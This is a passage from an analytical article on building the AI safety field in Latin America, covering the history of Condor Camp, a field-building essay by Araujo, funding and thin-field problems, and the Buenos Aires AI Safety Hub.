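Araujo divided the period into three phases. The first, growth, lasted until November 2022. Funders gave readily to experimental projects, including many in poorer countries. The people running them were often bright generalists from effective altruism who knew little about AI safety. Araujo thought this had seemed acceptable because most of these countries had no clear route into work on advanced AI, so a clumsy project could do little damage. It might also find overlooked talent or show what worked in a new country. The pilot in Cusco belongs to this phase.

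It was hard to explain why a Brazilian student should care. Araujo recommended approaching AI through more familiar causes and describing unlikely catastrophes by their effects on everyday problems. COVID-19, for example, had disrupted schools, health systems and economic growth, so someone who cared mainly about education had a reason to care about pandemics.

The crisis phase began when FTX collapsed and lasted until March 2023. Araujo thought the shortage of money hit organisers in poorer countries especially hard, because more of them help pay their families' bills and feel they have few chances to succeed. Some left for steadier work and would not return when grants arrived months later, so a delay in funding could end a project that the funder still wanted to support.

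The community's reputation also suffered when prominent members were involved in scandals over racism and sexual harassment. Araujo wrote that an affiliation with a famous university was little help if the first search result for someone's name was damning. He had heard from Brazil, India and Mexico that professors and other experts were warning newcomers, including Condor Camp participants, that AI safety work was "doomsday cult-like" and not rigorous. He believed this had put some people off.

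He called this evidence anecdotal and did not say how many students had received such a warning or left because of one. If the warnings came during the crisis, they reached either alumni of the Cusco camp or students connected with the second one. Even a few warnings could have mattered to a camp of 13 people, since students depend on their professors for references and supervision.

Some organisers used the crisis well. Araujo praised a group in India for spending the time learning and planning. Others kept accurate information about AI safety available while journalists were more interested in the field's links to controversial billionaires.

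In the "mainstream" phase, from March 2023, AI safety became much easier to bring up. Existential risk reached Brazil's national news after Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, spoke publicly about the dangers of AI. Funding gradually returned for projects that met a higher standard, and people associated AI safety less with effective altruism and its scandals.

But many other groups now wanted to talk about AI. An official who had a frustrating first meeting with unprepared AI safety advocates could turn to someone else and might never come back. Araujo therefore wanted organisers to keep the higher standards of the crisis phase after it ended.

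### Start small and ask for criticism

His main advice was to start with a small educational project, such as learning the subject with a few colleagues or running a talent search, and not to advertise it widely at first. Organisers would learn from running it, and a failure would do little harm. If they later reached very able people, those people would challenge them and show them where their understanding was weak. Participants who came to trust the organisers might also introduce them to others.

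Araujo also urged organisers to seek criticism from experienced people before investing much time. He suspected that newcomers in poorer countries often overestimated the risk of asking for it, because they were not used to how freely people in the field's main centres ask for comments on unfinished work.

Some newcomers wanted to start by influencing regional policy through research or meetings with policymakers. Araujo thought this was a mistake in most cases. An organiser should approach senior decision-makers only with a track record and encouragement from experienced people.

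This advice is sensible, but the essay doesn't compare projects that started small with projects that did not. Condor Camp was a talent search and Rethink Priorities could provide early criticism, but the camp's pilot took 13 students to another country, which is a more ambitious start than a study group. impactRIO, which taught a ten-session course at its own university, followed the advice more closely.

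### How field-building could do harm

Araujo worried that poor work would spoil the field's reputation for everyone who came later, a risk he called "poisoning the well". He also worried that field-building would speed up the development of more capable AI, and saw two ways this could happen.

One route was through governments. Araujo expected many developing countries to feel they had to keep up with AI. He compared this with environmental policy in Brazil, where presidents of both left and right have presented protection as a luxury for countries that have already developed. An organiser could appeal to this attitude by presenting safety work as a way to catch up with the leading countries, but competing powers could use the same argument to justify racing ahead. Araujo noted that the British prime minister had recently combined safety with a call to speed up the country's AI capability.

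The other was that participants might go on to work on capabilities. Araujo knew people who had emigrated to study safety and ended up in capabilities research, and at a recent effective altruism conference he had met at least three people who wanted to work on "AI apps". He also cited a well-informed person who thought that candidates for AI safety teams had not improved in recent years, which would count against field-building in general. These stories show that the risk is real but not how common it is, and Condor Camp's published surveys don't report how many alumni went into capabilities work.

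A commenter on the essay replied that organisers should probably worry less about accelerating AI, because "the cat is out of the bag". Araujo agreed that the concern was smaller than in the earlier phases but did not want people to dismiss it. He wrote that organisers could still direct people into ineffective work or damage the field's reputation, at a time when early mistakes might be hard to reverse. Neither example is about acceleration, so he concedes much of the commenter's point. But AI safety still loses a talented student who joins a capabilities team, even if one more engineer hardly speeds that team up.

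Araujo also listed reasons why he might be wrong. He might be too cautious, because public interest could fade and the first groups to speak might set the terms of the debate. Or he might not be cautious enough, since organisers should pause field-building altogether if it helps capabilities more than safety. He also acknowledged that poorer countries might differ so much that his generalisations applied only to his own country.

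### An ending without an announcement

Condor Initiative does not appear to have published a closing statement, so neither the exact date nor the cause of the camp's end is public. The last camp with a published report was held in South Africa in November 2024. According to the 2026 survey of AI safety in Latin America, Condor Camp has "since wound down", so it ended at some point between that camp and the survey.

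The organisers were not planning to stop in 2024. Condor Camp's proposal for South Africa described the country as the start of an expansion to other continents. In comments on Manifund, probably from 2025, Medina still mentions "my own work at Condor Initiative", and her profile there gives her title as director. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile of Araujo lists Condor Initiative among the organisations he advises. Neither profile is good evidence that the organisation is still active, because people often leave old positions on such pages. But the survey refers only to the camp, so the organisation may have continued after the camp ended.

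The survey's author concludes that there was enough interest to create the region's two best-known programmes, Condor Camp and the AI Futures Fellowship, but that the field was too thin to keep them going. The fellowship, at ITAM, a university in Mexico City, has also closed. It brought people to the city for eight weeks in January and February 2024, so it was running when Condor Camp held its third camp there.

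The author calls the field thin because it lacks senior people, permanent institutions and varied sources of money. The region's oldest efforts date only from 2022, so few people have had time to become senior. Researchers produce good work at hackathons (short, intensive research competitions) and as volunteers, but the region has no permanent laboratory where one project can build on the last. Nearly all the money comes from foreign funders linked to effective altruism. The author sees this as a problem of legitimacy as well as stability, because local institutions don't want to appear to serve someone else's agenda.

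This is more serious because some professors were telling students to stay away from the field, and universities are its obvious permanent home.

The author estimates that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has spent roughly $800,000 on building AI safety capacity in the region. If that figure is meant to include Condor Camp, it must be too low, because Open Philanthropy's two grants to the camp exceed it by about $154,000. The higher total makes the region look more dependent on one funder, and the camp received a large share of the money.

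The thin-field explanation is plausible, but the author gives no evidence about Condor Camp's own decision to close. Its last known grant may have run out, or the funder may have declined to renew it. The team may have been short-staffed, since one member had left before the South African camp and Araujo had moved to policy research. The organisers may also have decided that other programmes now did the job better. ML4Good also relied on Open Philanthropy and faced the same thin field when it ran bootcamps in Brazil, yet it kept going. It could spread its staff and preparation over courses in many countries, which Condor Initiative had only begun to do.

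### People who leave

The survey divides the region's work into three approaches: fitting into institutions in richer countries, building separate ones at home, and adapting foreign ideas to suit the region and influence the rest of the world. It calls the third *antropofagia*, or cultural cannibalism, a term Brazilian modernists of the 1920s used for digesting foreign influences rather than copying or refusing them. An example is MiJaBench, a test from the Federal University of Goiás that applies a standard method, attacking a model with harmful requests, in Portuguese and English. The results showed that how often a model refused could change sharply depending on which minority group the request targeted.

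Condor Camp mostly took the first approach, preparing students for openings that were largely abroad. Such a programme tends to lose the people who could later run it. The survey lists Araujo among the Latin Americans now doing this work at institutions in the North.

Whether this is a failure depends on where AI safety work does the most good. A commenter on the survey, who had looked at the choices facing early-career people in Chile, thought most of the strongest opportunities were in the US, China, the UK or the EU, and that people who preferred local projects usually lacked a strong case for them. If so, the camp succeeded by sending a few able students abroad, even though it left no permanent Brazilian institution. The survey's author replies, in effect, that some work is best done locally. Safety measures often fail in languages other than English, and native speakers are well placed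 to find out where.

### The Buenos Aires alternative

The survey's author thinks the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH) is probably the region's largest and most established AI safety community. It began in 2024 and is built around one city and its main university, so people can keep coming back after their first course. BAISH's *Help the Argentinian AI Safety community grow*, a 2026 funding appeal, reports more than 250 members in its online group and more than 80 people across its courses. Its monthly events draw 50 to 80 people, about half newcomers.

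Members can move from an introductory course to a workshop, then to short research projects and finally to AISAR, a research scholarship. AISAR had six scholars in the second half of 2025 and was due to take 15 in its next round. According to BAISH, scholars work 20 hours a week for six months and receive $600 a month plus money for computing. The stipend totals $3,600 per scholar, excluding the costs of computing, mentors and staff. This is about $1,000 more than Condor Initiative spent per student on a week in South Africa.

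BAISH says it was instrumental in placing at least five members in full-time AI safety roles and helped 20 members into outside fellowships and training programmes. The two figures may overlap, and the five include some of BAISH's own directors. Eight of the 20 went to ML4Good and four to SPAR, the part-time programme that Condor Camp had counted among "AI safety positions". BAISH's count of five full-time roles is therefore a stricter measure than Condor Camp's 4%, but BAISH has no comparison group either. It also sends many people to outside employers such as Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons.

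Unlike Condor Camp, BAISH has a public list of research, with seven pieces from June to November 2025: three hackathon entries, two preprints, a workshop paper and a master's thesis. One hackathon entry, which won first place, found four ways around a proposed moratorium on superintelligent AI. José Pedro Faustino, the Brazilian who had first heard of AI safety at Condor Camp, co-wrote the workshop paper, which combined several AI judges to approximate human preferences.

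The list also shows how much BAISH depends on two people. On six of the seven pieces, the only author BAISH marks as its own is a co-founder, either Eitan Sprejer or Luca De Leo. If they left, BAISH could face the same shortage of senior people that the survey's author sees across the region.

Its finances are fragile too. Sixteen volunteers run the hub, and BAISH says it cannot use its funding so far for salaries. The directors have donated money for a part-time operations lead and some community managers. The appeal lists four grants totalling $60,500, one of them from Coefficient Giving, which also supports AISAR. BAISH wanted to pay senior staff $3,000 a month each. At that rate, Condor Camp's 2024 grant would have covered one salary for about 18 years.

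In *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* (2026), Jose Gelves, who ran a hackathon site in Colombia, names BAISH as the model to copy. The event attracted 179 applicants and cost $104 per participant, so Gelves concluded that the main constraint was organisers' time rather than talent or money. Time and money are hard to separate, though, because a salary lets an organiser give a project more than a few spare hours. BAISH was asking for $27,000 to fund one and a half posts for six months, and thought the most likely reason for failure would be not finding the right person.
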